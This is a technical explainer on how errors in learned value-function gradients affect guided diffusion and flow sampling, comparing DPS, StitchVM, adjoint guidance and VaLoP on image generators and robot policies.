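# How errors in a learned value function compound during guided diffusion and flow sampling

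## Guided sampling and the value function it follows

Diffusion and flow models train on a large collection of images, proteins or recorded robot movements, then produce new samples that resemble the collection. Both start from random noise and turn it into a finished sample through a few dozen to a thousand small updates. Often the sample must also meet a specific goal, such as an image matching its prompt or a molecule binding to a particular protein. Guidance steers a trained model towards such a goal without retraining it, by adding a term to every update. This term comes from an estimate of how good the finished sample will be. The estimate is rarely exact, so each update introduces an error, and the next update starts from a sample that already contains it.

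### From noise to a sample

Let time $t$ run from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (finished sample). To train a flow model, take a data sample $x_1$ and a draw of Gaussian noise $x_0$, and mix them along a straight line:

$$x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,x_1 .$$

A neural network receives $x_t$ and $t$ and learns, by least squares, to predict the direction $x_1 - x_0$. Many pairs of noise and data could have produced the same mixture, so the best available prediction is their average,

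$$b_t(x) = \mathbb{E}[x_1 - x_0 \mid x_t = x],$$

which is the velocity field. Since $x_1 - x_0 = (x_1 - x_t)/(1-t)$, the velocity points from the current state towards the mean of the posterior over clean samples, meaning the distribution of finished samples that are compatible with the current noisy state. For images, as *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models* (2026) explains, this is the average of all the noise-free images that fit the noisy one.

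Sampling in the deterministic form means solving the ordinary differential equation (ODE) $\dot{x}_t = b_t(x_t)$ from a random starting point. The simplest solver is Euler's, which repeats

$$x_{t+\Delta} = x_t + \Delta\, b_t(x_t)$$

until $t = 1$. Chance enters only through the starting noise.

The stochastic form adds fresh noise at every step. Noise alone would spread the samples too widely, so the sampler needs a compensating pull towards regions where samples are dense. The score $\nabla \log \rho_t$ supplies it, where $\rho_t$ is the density of the noisy states at time $t$. With a noise schedule $\sigma_t$ and Brownian motion $B_t$, the stochastic differential equation (SDE) is

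$$dX_t = \Big(b_t(X_t) + \tfrac12 \sigma_t\sigma_t^\top \nabla\log\rho_t(X_t)\Big)\,dt + \sigma_t\, dB_t .$$

No second network is needed, because for the straight-line mixture the score can be computed from $b_t$ as $\nabla\log\rho_t(x) = (t\,b_t(x) - x)/(1-t)$. The spreading from the noise and the pull from the score term cancel exactly in the equation for the density, so the ODE and the SDE have the same distribution of states at every time $t$, whatever $\sigma_t$ is. Their individual trajectories differ, and *A Unified Measure-Theoretic View of Diffusion, Score-Based, and Flow Matching Generative Models* (2026) notes that numerical error also shows up differently in the two.

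### What guidance aims at

Call the pretrained model, before any guidance, the base model, and write $\rho_1$ for its distribution of finished samples. A reward $r(x)$ gives each finished sample a score. The target of guided sampling is the tilted distribution

$$\tilde\rho_1(x) \propto \rho_1(x)\, e^{\lambda r(x)},$$

where the guidance strength $\lambda$ sets how hard the sampler is to be steered. At $\lambda = 0$ this is the base distribution, and as $\lambda$ grows the mass moves to the samples with the highest reward. The exponential form has a justification. Chang, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Alignment for Diffusion Models via Doob's Matching*, start from the observation that maximising expected reward alone can lead to degenerate samples. Subtracting a penalty for distance from the base model, $\frac{1}{\lambda}\mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\rho_1)$, gives an objective whose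 exact maximiser is the tilted distribution.

The reward applies to finished samples, but the sampler has to act on noisy ones. The value function carries the reward back to earlier times:

$$V_t(x) = \frac{1}{\lambda}\log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\lambda r(X_1)} \mid X_t = x\big].$$

At $t = 1$, the value function equals the reward. For small $\lambda$, it is approximately the expected reward plus $\lambda/2$ times the variance of the reward.

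For example, suppose the data consist of two equally likely points, $-1$ with reward 0 and $+1$ with reward 1. With $\lambda = 2$, the tilted distribution puts probability $e^2/(1+e^2) \approx 0.88$ on $+1$. At a noisy state halfway between the two points, where both outcomes are equally likely, the expected reward is 0.5, but the value is $\tfrac12\log\frac{1+e^2}{2} \approx 0.72$ because the exponential gives the good outcome more weight. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the value at the same state is 0.51.

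### Why the exact guidance term is a gradient of the value function

The sampler should produce each whole path with a probability changed in proportion to $e^{\lambda r(X_1)}$. The average weight of all the paths that pass through $x$ at time $t$ is

$$h_t(x) = \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\lambda r(X_1)} \mid X_t = x\big] = e^{\lambda V_t(x)},$$

the Doob $h$-function, after the probabilist Joseph Doob.

Now look at one short step of length $\Delta$. From $x$, the base SDE moves to a point $y$ with a Gaussian distribution of covariance $\Delta\,\sigma_t\sigma_t^\top$. The reweighted sampler has to choose $y$ with probability proportional to that Gaussian times $h_{t+\Delta}(y)$, since $h$ accounts for everything that can follow. Over so short a distance $\log h$ is almost linear in $y$. Multiplying a Gaussian by the exponential of a linear function leaves its covariance alone and shifts its mean by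 the covariance times the slope, which here is $\Delta\,\sigma_t\sigma_t^\top\nabla\log h_t(x)$. Dividing by $\Delta$ gives the extra drift, and the guided SDE is

$$dX_t = \Big(b_t + \tfrac12\sigma_t\sigma_t^\top\nabla\log\rho_t + \lambda\,\sigma_t\sigma_t^\top\nabla V_t\Big)dt + \sigma_t\,dB_t .$$

This change of process is the Doob $h$-transform. Dandapanthula and Boffi (2026), in *Are we really tilting?*, prove it in continuous time with Girsanov's theorem, which converts a change in path probabilities into a change in drift. Chang and colleagues use the same theorem to derive the same drift term for a diffusion with $\sigma_t = \sqrt2$, where it equals $2\nabla\log h_t$.

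The deterministic form has half the guidance. The density of the guided process at time $t$ is proportional to $\rho_t h_t$, so its score is $\nabla\log\rho_t + \lambda\nabla V_t$. Turning an SDE into the ODE with the same densities means dropping the noise and subtracting $\tfrac12\sigma_t\sigma_t^\top$ times the current score. The subtraction removes the base model's compensating pull and half of the guidance term:

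$$\dot x_t = b_t(x_t) + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\,\sigma_t\sigma_t^\top\nabla V_t(x_t).$$

The schedule $\sigma_t$ stays in the formula even though the sampler no longer adds noise.

Guided sampling produces the tilted distribution only if the noise schedule makes the finished sample independent of the starting noise. Guidance cannot change where a path starts, so each path receives weight $e^{\lambda r(X_1)}/h_0(X_0)$. If the finished sample depends on the starting noise, $h_0$ varies with the starting point and biases the result. Domingo-Enrich, Drozdzal and colleagues (2024) call this the initial value function bias in *Adjoint Matching*. In the extreme case $\sigma_t = 0$, the starting noise completely determines the sample, so every path has weight 1 and guidance has no effect.

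Their remedy is a "memoryless" schedule, one that makes $X_0$ and $X_1$ independent. For the straight-line mixture the standard choice is $\sigma_t = \sqrt{2(1-t)/t}$ times the identity matrix, which is infinite at $t = 0$ and falls to zero at $t = 1$. The heavy early noise erases the starting point. With this schedule $h_0$ is a constant, and the expectation in $V_t$ runs over the same posterior over clean samples as in training. Working out the gradient under that posterior gives

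$$\lambda\nabla V_t(x) = \frac{t}{(1-t)^2}\Big(\tilde{\mathbb{E}}[X_1\mid X_t = x] - \mathbb{E}[X_1\mid X_t=x]\Big),$$

where $\tilde{\mathbb{E}}$ is the mean after reweighting the posterior by $e^{\lambda r}$. Put this into the guided ODE, with $\tfrac12\sigma_t^2 = (1-t)/t$, and the old posterior mean cancels. The velocity becomes $(\tilde{\mathbb{E}}[X_1\mid X_t=x]-x)/(1-t)$, exactly what a flow model would have learned had its training data come from the tilted distribution in the first place.

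The infinite noise at $t=0$ makes the schedule numerically unstable, and Dandapanthula and Boffi note that practitioners use other schedules instead. Samplers with those schedules keep some of the initial value function bias even with a perfect value function.

### Classifiers, prompts and robot critics

Several familiar methods are cases of this construction, some exact and some approximate. In classifier guidance, which Dhariwal and Nichol introduced in 2021, the user wants samples with a label $y$, such as "dog". If $r(x) = \log p(y\mid x)$ and $\lambda = 1$, the tilted distribution is the distribution of samples with that label, and $h_t(x)$ is the probability of the label given the noisy state. A classifier trained on noisy images can estimate this probability.

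Users usually multiply the classifier's gradient by a scale $w$ above 1, and the result no longer matches the exact guidance term. For the target $\rho_1(x)\,p(y\mid x)^w$, the exact term is the gradient of $\log\mathbb{E}[p(y\mid X_1)^w\mid X_t]$, while the scaled classifier gives the gradient of $w\log\mathbb{E}[p(y\mid X_1)\mid X_t]$. For example, if the finished image fully determines the label, $p(y\mid x)$ is always 0 or 1, so setting $w=2$ doubles the guidance but leaves the target unchanged.

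Classifier-free guidance uses one network to learn the score both with the prompt, $s(x,y)$, and without it, $s(x)$. The sampler follows $(1+w)\,s(x,y) - w\,s(x)$, so the difference between the two scores serves as the value gradient. Mirafzali and Marinescu (2026), in *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models*, explain why for $w>0$ this does not sample $\rho_1(x)\,p(y\mid x)^{1+w}$ either. At each noise level the combination is the score of some tilted density, but those densities are not noised versions of any single distribution. They review work showing that in simple settings the method pushes samples to the extremes of a class. Image generators with perfectly trained networks would still show this effect, since it comes from the formula.

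A robot policy can also be a diffusion or flow model that turns noise into the robot's next actions, given its sensor readings. The reward then comes from a critic, a network that estimates the total future payoff of those actions. In reinforcement learning the critic is often called the "value function", but here the critic is $r$, and $V_t$ extends it to partly denoised actions. *On the Guidance of Flow Matching* (Feng, Wu et al., 2025) tests guidance of this general kind on offline reinforcement learning, where policies learn from recorded data. It also derives a guidance formula for flows whose starting noise is not Gaussian or is paired with the data in advance. When the noise is Gaussian and drawn independently of the data, the formula reduces to a multiple of $\nabla\log h_t$.

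### Four ways to miss the target

Mirafzali and Marinescu split the error of an unguided diffusion sampler into three parts, which come from a slightly wrong starting distribution, a wrong score and finite steps. The straight-line flow starts from exactly the right Gaussian, so only the other two remain, and guidance adds two more sources of error.

The base model may be wrong. In one analysis from the same survey, the best linear denoiser that a limited number of training samples allows shrinks low-variance directions too much and pulls samples towards the mean. Exact guidance would only reweight this distorted distribution. In their theory, Chang and colleagues assume a bound on the average squared error of the base score and study the guidance error separately.

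The reward itself may be wrong. Reward models for images are neural networks, and Domingo-Enrich and colleagues point out that they are vulnerable to adversarial examples, inputs that score undeservedly well and leave visible artifacts in the generated images. A more accurate value function does not fix this, because the tilted distribution itself gives more probability to images with these artifacts.

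The value gradient can be wrong even when the reward is correct. Dandapanthula and Boffi isolate this case using Gaussian data, a quadratic reward, an exact base model and the limit where the step size approaches zero. Their sampler replaces the expectation in $V_t$ with the reward of one sample from the posterior over clean samples. This approximation alone moves the mean of the generated samples too far towards the reward's peak and makes their spread too small. They identify it as a source of reward hacking, in which the measured reward rises while realism, or the quality the reward was meant to measure, declines.

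Finally, the steps may be too large. Dandapanthula and Boffi run FLUX.1, a text-to-image model with 12 billion parameters, in 28 steps. Suppose strong guidance pulls the state towards a point $a$ with velocity $-100\,(x-a)$ for part of such a run. The exact solution approaches $a$ without overshooting. An Euler step of length $1/28$ multiplies the distance to $a$ by $1 - 100/28 \approx -2.6$, so the state jumps over $a$ and lands more than twice as far away on the other side. Smaller steps remove this error completely, but not the others.

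The distance between the finished samples and the tilted distribution depends partly on how it is measured. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of $P$ from $Q$ is the average of $\log(p/q)$ over samples from $P$, and it is infinite if $P$ produces samples that $Q$ cannot. Total variation is the largest gap between the probabilities that $P$ and $Q$ give to the same event. The Wasserstein distance $W_2$ is the smallest root-mean-square distance over which probability mass can be moved to turn $P$ into $Q$. If $P$ always returns one image and $Q$ always returns the same image made imperceptibly brighter, the KL divergence is infinite and the total variation is 1, its maximum, while $W_2$ is tiny.

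Suppose now that the base model and the reward are right and the steps are small, so that only the value-gradient error is left:

$$e = (\text{estimated gradient of } V_t) - (\text{true gradient of } V_t).$$

An error $e$ in the value gradient adds $\lambda\,\sigma_t\sigma_t^\top e$ to the drift of the stochastic sampler and half of that to the velocity of the deterministic one. After the first step, the state is slightly off the correct path. The sampler then evaluates both the base velocity and the value gradient at this displaced state. The velocity there may carry the state back towards the correct path or further away, and the value gradient adds a new error. The error in the finished sample therefore depends on the errors added at every step and on how later steps shrink or amplify them.

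## How wrong the usual value-gradient estimates are at each noise level

The exact value gradient depends on every finished sample compatible with the current noisy state, and there are far too many to score at each step. Practical samplers instead approximate it by scoring a single predicted sample, training a network on noisy states, or backpropagating the reward's gradient along one sampling path. With one formula for the exact gradient, we can write down the error of each approximation and see at which noise levels it is large.

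### The value gradient as a covariance

These methods mostly aim at the expected reward, $V_t(x) \approx \mathbb{E}[r(X_1)\mid X_t=x]$, which is the value function to leading order in $\lambda$. To find its gradient, start from the straight-line mixture. For a given finished sample $x_1$, the noisy state $x$ is Gaussian with mean $t x_1$ and standard deviation $1-t$. Bayes' rule turns this into the posterior over clean samples, and differentiating its logarithm with respect to $x$ gives

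$$\nabla_x \log p(x_1\mid x) = \frac{t x_1 - x}{(1-t)^2} - \nabla\log\rho_t(x).$$

Posterior probabilities always sum to 1, so this expression must average to zero over the posterior. Subtracting its average leaves $\frac{t}{(1-t)^2}(x_1 - \hat x_1)$, where $\hat x_1 = \mathbb{E}[X_1\mid X_t=x]$ is the posterior mean. The gradient of the expected reward weights each possible reward by this factor:

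$$\nabla V_t(x) = \frac{t}{(1-t)^2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[r(X_1)(X_1-\hat x_1)\mid X_t=x\big] = \frac{t}{(1-t)^2}\,\mathrm{Cov}\big[X_1,\, r(X_1)\mid X_t=x\big].$$

*VaLoP* (Kim, 2026) proves this identity for any data distribution with finite variance. The covariance is a vector with one entry per coordinate, and it points towards the compatible finished samples with higher rewards.

In the earlier example with data points $-1$ and $+1$, the covariance at a noisy state is $2p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of $+1$ given that state. It is largest at $p = 0.5$, when the two outcomes are equally likely, and zero when the outcome is certain.

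### Scoring the one-step prediction

Diffusion posterior sampling (DPS), which Chung and colleagues introduced in 2023, is the most common plug-in estimate. One call to the base model gives the posterior mean, $\hat x_1(x) = x + (1-t)\,b_t(x)$. DPS evaluates $r$ at this single prediction and follows the gradient of $r(\hat x_1(x))$ with respect to $x$. By the chain rule, this gradient is $D_t^\top \nabla r(\hat x_1)$, where $D_t$ is the Jacobian of $\hat x_1$ with respect to $x$.

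Putting each coordinate of $X_1$ in the place of the reward in the covariance identity gives $D_t = \frac{t}{(1-t)^2}\mathrm{Cov}[X_1\mid X_t=x]$. DPS therefore computes the right covariance for the wrong reward. It replaces $r$ with its linear approximation $\bar r$ around $\hat x_1$, and its error is the part left out:

$$e_{\text{DPS}} = -\frac{t}{(1-t)^2}\,\mathrm{Cov}\big[X_1,\; r(X_1)-\bar r(X_1)\mid X_t=x\big].$$

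DPS is exact for a linear reward but can fail completely for a nonlinear one. Suppose that in the two-point example the reward is zero up to $x = 0.5$ and then rises linearly to 1 at $x = 1$. The predicted sample $\hat x_1 = 2p-1$ lies on the flat part of the reward whenever $p$ is below 0.75, so DPS gives no guidance until the sample already has a three-in-four chance of ending at $x = 1$.

Near pure noise, both the true gradient and this error shrink in proportion to $t$, so $e$ on its own can look harmless there. The sampler, however, multiplies the gradient by a schedule. In the guided ODE with the memoryless schedule the multiplier is $\lambda(1-t)/t$, and the resulting error in the velocity is

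$$-\frac{\lambda}{1-t}\,\mathrm{Cov}\big[X_1,\; r(X_1)-\bar r(X_1)\mid X_t=x\big].$$

At $t=0$ the posterior is the whole data distribution, so the covariance includes all the curvature of the reward between different kinds of samples. In the example, exact guidance starts with a velocity of $\lambda/2$, while DPS starts with zero. As $t$ approaches 1, the posterior narrows around one finished sample. If the data density and the reward are smooth there, the velocity error falls at least as fast as $(1-t)^2$.

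The early steps also determine the coarse structure. At $x = t$, the average position of samples on their way to $+1$, the probability of $+1$ is 53% at $t=0.2$, 88% at $t=0.5$ and more than 99.9% at $t=0.7$. After that, an accurate gradient can improve details but can hardly move the sample to the other point.

Feng and colleagues bound the error of the same kind of local approximation without assuming that $\lambda$ is small. Let $H$ be the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of second derivatives of $e^{\lambda r}$, $S$ the norm of the posterior covariance and $d$ the number of coordinates. The error $\delta g$ in the guidance velocity then satisfies

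$$\|\delta g\|^2 \le \left(\frac{H\,S\,d}{e^{\lambda r(\hat x_1)}}\right)^2 (C_1 + C_2),$$

where $C_1$ and $C_2$ depend on the variance of the original and the guided velocities. The bound is small when the reward varies gently or when the noisy state almost determines the finished sample, as it does near $t=1$. Since a large image has hundreds of thousands of coordinates even in the compressed form that generators use, the factor $d^2$ makes the bound far too loose to predict an actual error.

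This guarantee does at least concern the guidance itself. The older guarantee for DPS bounds the Jensen gap, which is the difference between a function's average value and its value at the average input. Feng and colleagues point out that this bounds the error in the value but not the gradient of that error. For instance, a value error of $0.01\sin(1000x)$ is never larger than 0.01, but its slope reaches 10.

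For discrete data, the plug-in error can persist to the end of sampling. *Plug-and-Play Guidance for Discrete Diffusion Models via Gradient-Informed Logit Correction* (Dou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured this error for a model that generates DNA by filling in masked letters, using reference values obtained by completing the same partial sequence many times. Scoring the model's predicted letter probabilities directly left a substantial error even in the last stages, probably because the reward network had learned from real sequences rather than blends of letters. Drawing whole sequences from the same probabilities and averaging their rewards gave a smaller error, which kept falling as the number of draws rose from 5 to 50.

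### Networks trained on noised images

A network that takes the noisy state as input avoids the linear approximation. *Stitched Value Model for Diffusion Alignment* (Go, Chung and colleagues, 2026) introduces such a network, StitchVM. Image reward models are designed for clean images, but the early layers of a diffusion model extract useful features from noisy ones, so StitchVM connects the first layers of the frozen diffusion model to the later layers of the reward model. To choose where to join them, the method fits a linear map between the two models' features for many pairs of layers and keeps the pair that matches best. The combined network is then trained briefly to predict, from a noised image, the original reward model's score for the clean image. The whole procedure takes about 10 GPU-hours with CLIP, a model that scores how well an image fits a text, and the image generator Stable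 Diffusion 3.5 (SD3.5) Medium.

Under squared error, the best prediction for a noisy image is the expected reward of the clean images compatible with it. Go and colleagues tested how well StitchVM versions of reward models perform as noise increases. On clean images, HPSv3, a model of human preferences, picks the image that people preferred in 85.5% of pairs. The stitched version scored 84.5% at $t=0.5$, 80.9% at $t=0.25$ and 75.7% at $t=0.1$. Some of this decline is unavoidable, because a very noisy image is compatible with many clean ones. The test also measures how well the model ranks images, while guidance needs the gradient of the predicted reward.

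The slope has an error of its own, because StitchVM learns from a fixed collection of images and the sampler visits the states of a particular generator. Write $q$ for the distribution of the training images. For a perfectly trained network whose reward is a linear function of the features it learns to match, Kim derives

$$e_{\text{StitchVM}} = \frac{t}{(1-t)^2}\Big(\mathrm{Cov}_q - \mathrm{Cov}_{\rho_1}\Big)\big[X_1,\; r(X_1)\mid X_t=x\big].$$

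StitchVM was trained on dataset images with an empty prompt, whereas the generator uses a specific one, so the two have different posteriors over the clean image. Near pure noise, the state carries little information, and each posterior approaches its full distribution. If the prompt is for a red bicycle, the early gradient therefore reflects what raises the reward among dataset images of all kinds, not just those of red bicycles. At low noise, both posteriors concentrate on nearly the same clean image and the difference disappears. Training on the generator's own samples would remove this mismatch.

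Even so, StitchVM did better than DPS in tests by Go and colleagues, who guided SD3.5 Medium with HPSv2, an earlier preference model. The average HPSv2 score was 0.283 for unguided images, 0.335 with DPS and 0.348 with StitchVM. Each image took 16.5 seconds with StitchVM and 52.8 seconds with DPS, which has to differentiate through the generator, the image decoder and the reward model at every step.

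### Gradients carried back along one path

Kim, Jun and colleagues (2026), in *Adjoint Guidance Flow*, start from a different question: how would a small push now change the reward at the end of this particular sampling run? (The first author is Jeongsol Kim; Kwanyoung Kim, who wrote *VaLoP*, is a co-author.) They guide robot policies, with a critic as the reward, and choose the pushes $u_t$ that maximise

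$$r(x_1) - \int_0^1 \frac{\|u_t\|^2}{2\beta}\,dt .$$

The solution is $u_t = \beta c_t$, where the costate $c_t = (\partial x_1/\partial x_t)^\top\nabla r(x_1)$ measures how sensitive the final reward is to the current state. To compute it, they run the sampler to the end, set $c_1 = \nabla r(x_1)$ and work backwards through the steps with

$$c_t = \Big(I + \Delta\,\frac{\partial b_t}{\partial x}\Big)^{\!\top} c_{t+\Delta}.$$

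A small network learns to predict $c_t$ from the noisy action, so the robot needs neither the critic nor differentiation at run time. The base model's derivatives can change sharply between neighbouring states, so the method averages them over four slightly perturbed copies of each state.

In *How to Guide Your Flow*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026) present Flow Map Reward Guidance (FMRG), which obtains the same kind of gradient without a guidance network. It uses a flow map $X_{t,1}$, a network that maps the state at time $t$ to the endpoint of the base ODE in one evaluation. The guidance is $\lambda\,\nabla X_{t,1}(x)^\top\nabla r(X_{t,1}(x))$, and they prove that it differs from the optimal control by a term of order $\lambda^2$. Replacing the flow map with a single Euler step gives DPS exactly.

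Both methods use one endpoint where the value gradient averages over the posterior. For a linear reward $r(x) = w^\top x$, Kim shows that a network that has learned the costate of the unguided path has the error

$$e_{\text{path}} = \Big(\frac{\partial x_1}{\partial x_t} - D_t\Big)^{\!\top} w .$$

With standard Gaussian data, the path gradient is too long by a factor of $\sqrt{t^2+(1-t)^2}\,/\,t$, which is 1.01 at $t=0.9$, 1.4 at $t=0.5$ and 9 at $t=0.1$. The factor is large early in sampling because the ODE is deterministic, so moving an early state moves the endpoint by about as much. Under the posterior, that state barely restricts the finished sample, so moving it changes the expected sample very little.

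This factor describes only the gradient, and the weight multiplying the gradient matters just as much. The memoryless weight $\lambda(1-t)/t$ falls during sampling, while adjoint guidance flow uses a constant weight. In the Gaussian example with weight $\lambda$, the path method's push is almost correct at $t=0.1$ but nine times too large at $t=0.9$. The choice of weight therefore determines whether path gradients push too hard early or late in sampling.

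Whether the difference is an error depends on the goal. Huang and colleagues deliberately trade reward against the size of the pushes instead of targeting the tilted distribution. Their method, FMRG, concentrates samples much more strongly than the tilted distribution does. For Gaussian data with variance 1, the reward $-\|x-a\|^2$ and $\lambda = 0.5$, their formulas give a variance of 0.5 for the tilted distribution, 0.15 for exact optimal control and 0.04 for FMRG. The lower variance is a drawback for an image generator that should offer varied results, but it matters less for a robot that needs only one good action.

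This may explain why path gradients work well on robots. Kim, Jun and colleagues tested adjoint guidance flow on a real robot arm in 75 paired episodes, using a guidance strength chosen in simulation. The success rate rose from 66.7% to 84.0%. QGF, a competing method that takes the critic's gradient at the one-step prediction and skips the base model's Jacobian, reached 68.0%.

### Looking ahead to a less noisy state

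Since a value network is more accurate at lower noise, Kim proposes to evaluate it there. The method, Value Gradient Lookahead and Pullback (VaLoP), takes one Euler step from the current state $x$ at time $t$ to a lookahead state at a later time $s$:

$$x_s = x + (s-t)\,b_t(x) = \kappa\,x + (1-\kappa)\,\hat x_1(x), \qquad \kappa = \frac{1-s}{1-t}.$$

The lookahead ratio $\kappa$ is the fraction of the current noise level that remains. The value network gives a gradient $g_s$ at $x_s$, but the sampler has to move $x$, so VaLoP pulls the gradient back through the step with the chain rule:

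$$g = g_s + (s-t)\Big(\frac{\partial b_t}{\partial x}\Big)^{\!\top} g_s = \kappa\,g_s + (1-\kappa)\,D_t^\top g_s .$$

At $\kappa = 1$ there is no lookahead, and the formula is StitchVM's guidance. At $\kappa = 0$ the lookahead state is the predicted clean sample, and the formula becomes DPS if the network returns the true reward for clean samples.

With $P = \kappa I + (1-\kappa) D_t$ for the Jacobian of the step, the error splits into two parts:

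$$e = \underbrace{P^\top\big[g_s - \nabla V_s(x_s)\big]}_{\text{network error at the lookahead state}} + \underbrace{P^\top\nabla V_s(x_s) - \nabla V_t(x)}_{\text{bias of the single step}} .$$

Looking further ahead tends to reduce the network error, while the step bias goes from zero at $\kappa=1$ to the full DPS error at $\kappa=0$. Kim supports the claim about the network with a bound. If rewards lie between $-B$ and $B$, the average error in the value at time $s$ is at most $B\sqrt{2\Delta_s}$, with

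$$\Delta_s = \mathrm{KL}(\rho_1\,\|\,q) - \mathrm{KL}(\rho_s\,\|\,q_s),$$

where $q_s$ is the noised version of the training distribution $q$. This mismatch starts at $\mathrm{KL}(\rho_1\|q)$ for pure noise, never increases with $s$ and reaches zero at the finished sample. Like the Jensen-gap guarantee, however, it covers the value and leaves the slope open. Kim acknowledges that the gradient error need not fall steadily, because the factor $s/(1-s)^2$ grows as the covariances converge.

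Kim first tests the analysis on a mixture of three two-dimensional Gaussians, where the exact value gradient is known. The value network learned from data in which the rewarded component was displaced and held only 3% of the probability. All samplers started from the exact tilted distribution at $t=0.1$, so their results differ only because of the subsequent guidance. DPS lost alignment with the exact gradient as noise increased and concentrated samples from the rewarded component too close to its centre. The learned value was least accurate at the highest noise and sent too few samples to that component. Adjoint guidance flow lost alignment faster than DPS and left many samples in regions where the data have almost no mass. VaLoP came closest to the target distribution, but the experiment was designed to include the mismatch that VaLoP corrects. VaLoP's accuracy curve also omits the bias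 of the lookahead step, because it compares the network with the exact gradient at the lookahead state.

The exact gradient is unknown on SD3.5 Medium, so Kim measured how much a small move in each method's direction raised the final HPSv2 score. The test used 16 states in each of four noise ranges and averaged over eight completions. Moves along the DPS and StitchVM gradients raised the score less than half as much at high noise as at low noise. This drop alone does not show that the directions were poor, because the covariance identity implies that the true slope is also shallower near pure noise. Comparing methods at the same noise level is more informative. VaLoP matched StitchVM at low noise and gained the most at intermediate noise.

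Varying the lookahead ratio shows the trade-off between the two parts of the error. Kim guided SD3.5 Medium with HPSv2 on 200 prompts and also recorded scores from PickScore, a preference model not used for guidance. The unguided HPSv2 score was 0.287.

| Lookahead ratio $\kappa$ | HPSv2 | PickScore |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (StitchVM) | 0.358 | 23.28 |
| 0.8 | 0.385 | 23.79 |
| 0.6 | 0.382 | 23.79 |
| 0.4 | 0.369 | 23.60 |
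| 0.2 | 0.359 | 23.41 |
| 0 (DPS form) | 0.352 | 23.30 |

Kim uses a ratio of 0.6, chosen on other prompts. At that ratio, following $g_s$ without pulling it back gives only 0.365, so most of the improvement over StitchVM comes from the pullback. The pullback also helped in a check with a linear reward and 10,000 random Gaussian distributions in eight dimensions, where the average cosine with the exact gradient was 0.986 with it and 0.932 without it.

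The theory fits text-to-image models less well than it fits these Gaussians. For an exact posterior mean, $D_t$ is a scaled covariance matrix and therefore symmetric. With classifier-free guidance, the prediction is not an exact posterior mean, and Kim measures a strongly asymmetric Jacobian on SD3.5. Using the Jacobian without its transpose lowers HPSv2 to 0.368. Using classifier-free guidance at full strength in the pullback also gives 0.368, so VaLoP uses a weaker setting there. On FLUX.1-dev, which has the effect of classifier-free guidance built into its weights, the pullback hardly changes HPSv2 (0.327 without it, 0.329 with it).

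### Results on images and robots

The pullback needs a backward pass through the generator at every step. VaLoP-Fast replaces it with an extra network that predicts the correction $g - g_s$. The correction depends on the reward only through $g_s$, so one such network per image generator works for every reward. On SD3.5 Medium, an image takes 54.5 seconds with DPS, 30.4 with VaLoP, 17.8 with StitchVM and 15.4 with VaLoP-Fast. Kim compared these methods on three generators and three rewards (HPSv2, CLIP and a predictor of aesthetic ratings). Each score below is from the reward used to guide the images.

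| Generator and reward | Unguided | DPS | StitchVM | VaLoP | VaLoP-Fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD3.5 Medium, HPSv2 | 0.286 | 0.361 | 0.366 | 0.382 | 0.387 |
| SD3.5 Medium, aesthetic | 5.35 | 5.88 | 5.97 | 6.17 | 6.04 |
| SD3.5 Medium, CLIP | 28.8 | 34.3 | 34.4 | 36.0 | 35.0 |
| SD3.5 Large, HPSv2 | 0.294 | 0.349 | 0.360 | 0.371 | 0.368 |
| SD3.5 Large, aesthetic | 5.46 | 5.84 | 5.81 | 5.99 | 6.14 |
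| SD3.5 Large, CLIP | 28.6 | 32.1 | 32.4 | 33.7 | 33.7 |
| FLUX.1-dev, HPSv2 | 0.298 | 0.320 | 0.314 | 0.328 | 0.333 |
| FLUX.1-dev, aesthetic | 5.73 | 5.82 | 5.89 | 6.00 | 5.93 |
| FLUX.1-dev, CLIP | 27.7 | 29.3 | 29.6 | 30.8 | 30.4 |

Both versions of VaLoP beat both older methods in every row. A higher reward could still mean more reward hacking, so it is useful to also look at the GenEval benchmark, which checks whether an image contains the requested objects in the right number, colour and position. When HPSv2 guided SD3.5 Medium, StitchVM lowered the GenEval score from 0.694 to 0.647, while VaLoP raised it to 0.726. VaLoP therefore improved the preference score without making the images follow the prompt less closely. These scores don't measure how close the images are to the tilted distribution, because nobody can sample from it exactly at this scale.

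The robot results are weaker evidence. Kim guided two existing policies in simulation, SmolVLA on three task suites from the LIBERO benchmark and $\pi_{0.5}$ on 18 tasks from RoboCasa. On LIBERO, the base policy succeeded in 61.4% of episodes, DPS-style guidance in 65.3%, QGF and adjoint guidance flow in 65.7%, VaLoP in 66.3% and VaLoP-Fast in 67.0%. On RoboCasa, the base policy reached 44.6%, adjoint guidance flow 45.9%, QGF 47.1% and both versions of VaLoP 47.4%. With 1,500 episodes, the standard error of each LIBERO rate is about 1.2 percentage points, as large as most of the gaps between guidance methods. Kim also picked the best of several guidance strengths for every method using the success rates that the study reports. The results show a clear improvement over the base policy on LIBERO ($p = 0.0003$ for VaLoP), but they don't establish how the guidance methods rank.

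Kim tested the explanation more directly in a smaller robot experiment, training value networks for SmolVLA in different ways and using each with and without the lookahead on the ten tasks of LIBERO's Goal suite. The lookahead raised success from 77.8% to 80.6% for a network trained on artificially noised actions, and from 80.2% to 80.4% for one trained on states from the policy's own sampling paths. We would expect this pattern if the lookahead mainly repairs a mismatch between training and sampling states, but these differences, too, are within the noise of 500 episodes.

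### When the Jacobian does harm

DPS, the path methods and VaLoP all differentiate the base model, but its training penalizes errors in its predictions and does not directly penalize errors in their derivatives. Dou and colleagues found that the largest singular value of their DNA model's Jacobian was about $10^4$ to $10^5$ times the smallest. This ratio alone does not prove that the Jacobian is wrong, because an exact denoiser for data near a thin surface also has a large ratio, as the posterior covariance is almost zero perpendicular to the surface. DNA poses a further difficulty because its letters cannot change by small amounts.

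Gradient-informed logit correction leaves out the Jacobian and adds the reward gradient directly to the model's logits, the numbers that determine the predicted letter probabilities. This gave higher rewards than guiding through the Jacobian. For generated DNA sequences meant to activate genes in a liver cell line, the activity predicted by a model trained on separate data averaged 0.17 without guidance, 4.84 with the best earlier training-free method and 7.04 with this method. DRAKES, which fine-tunes the generator, reached 5.61.

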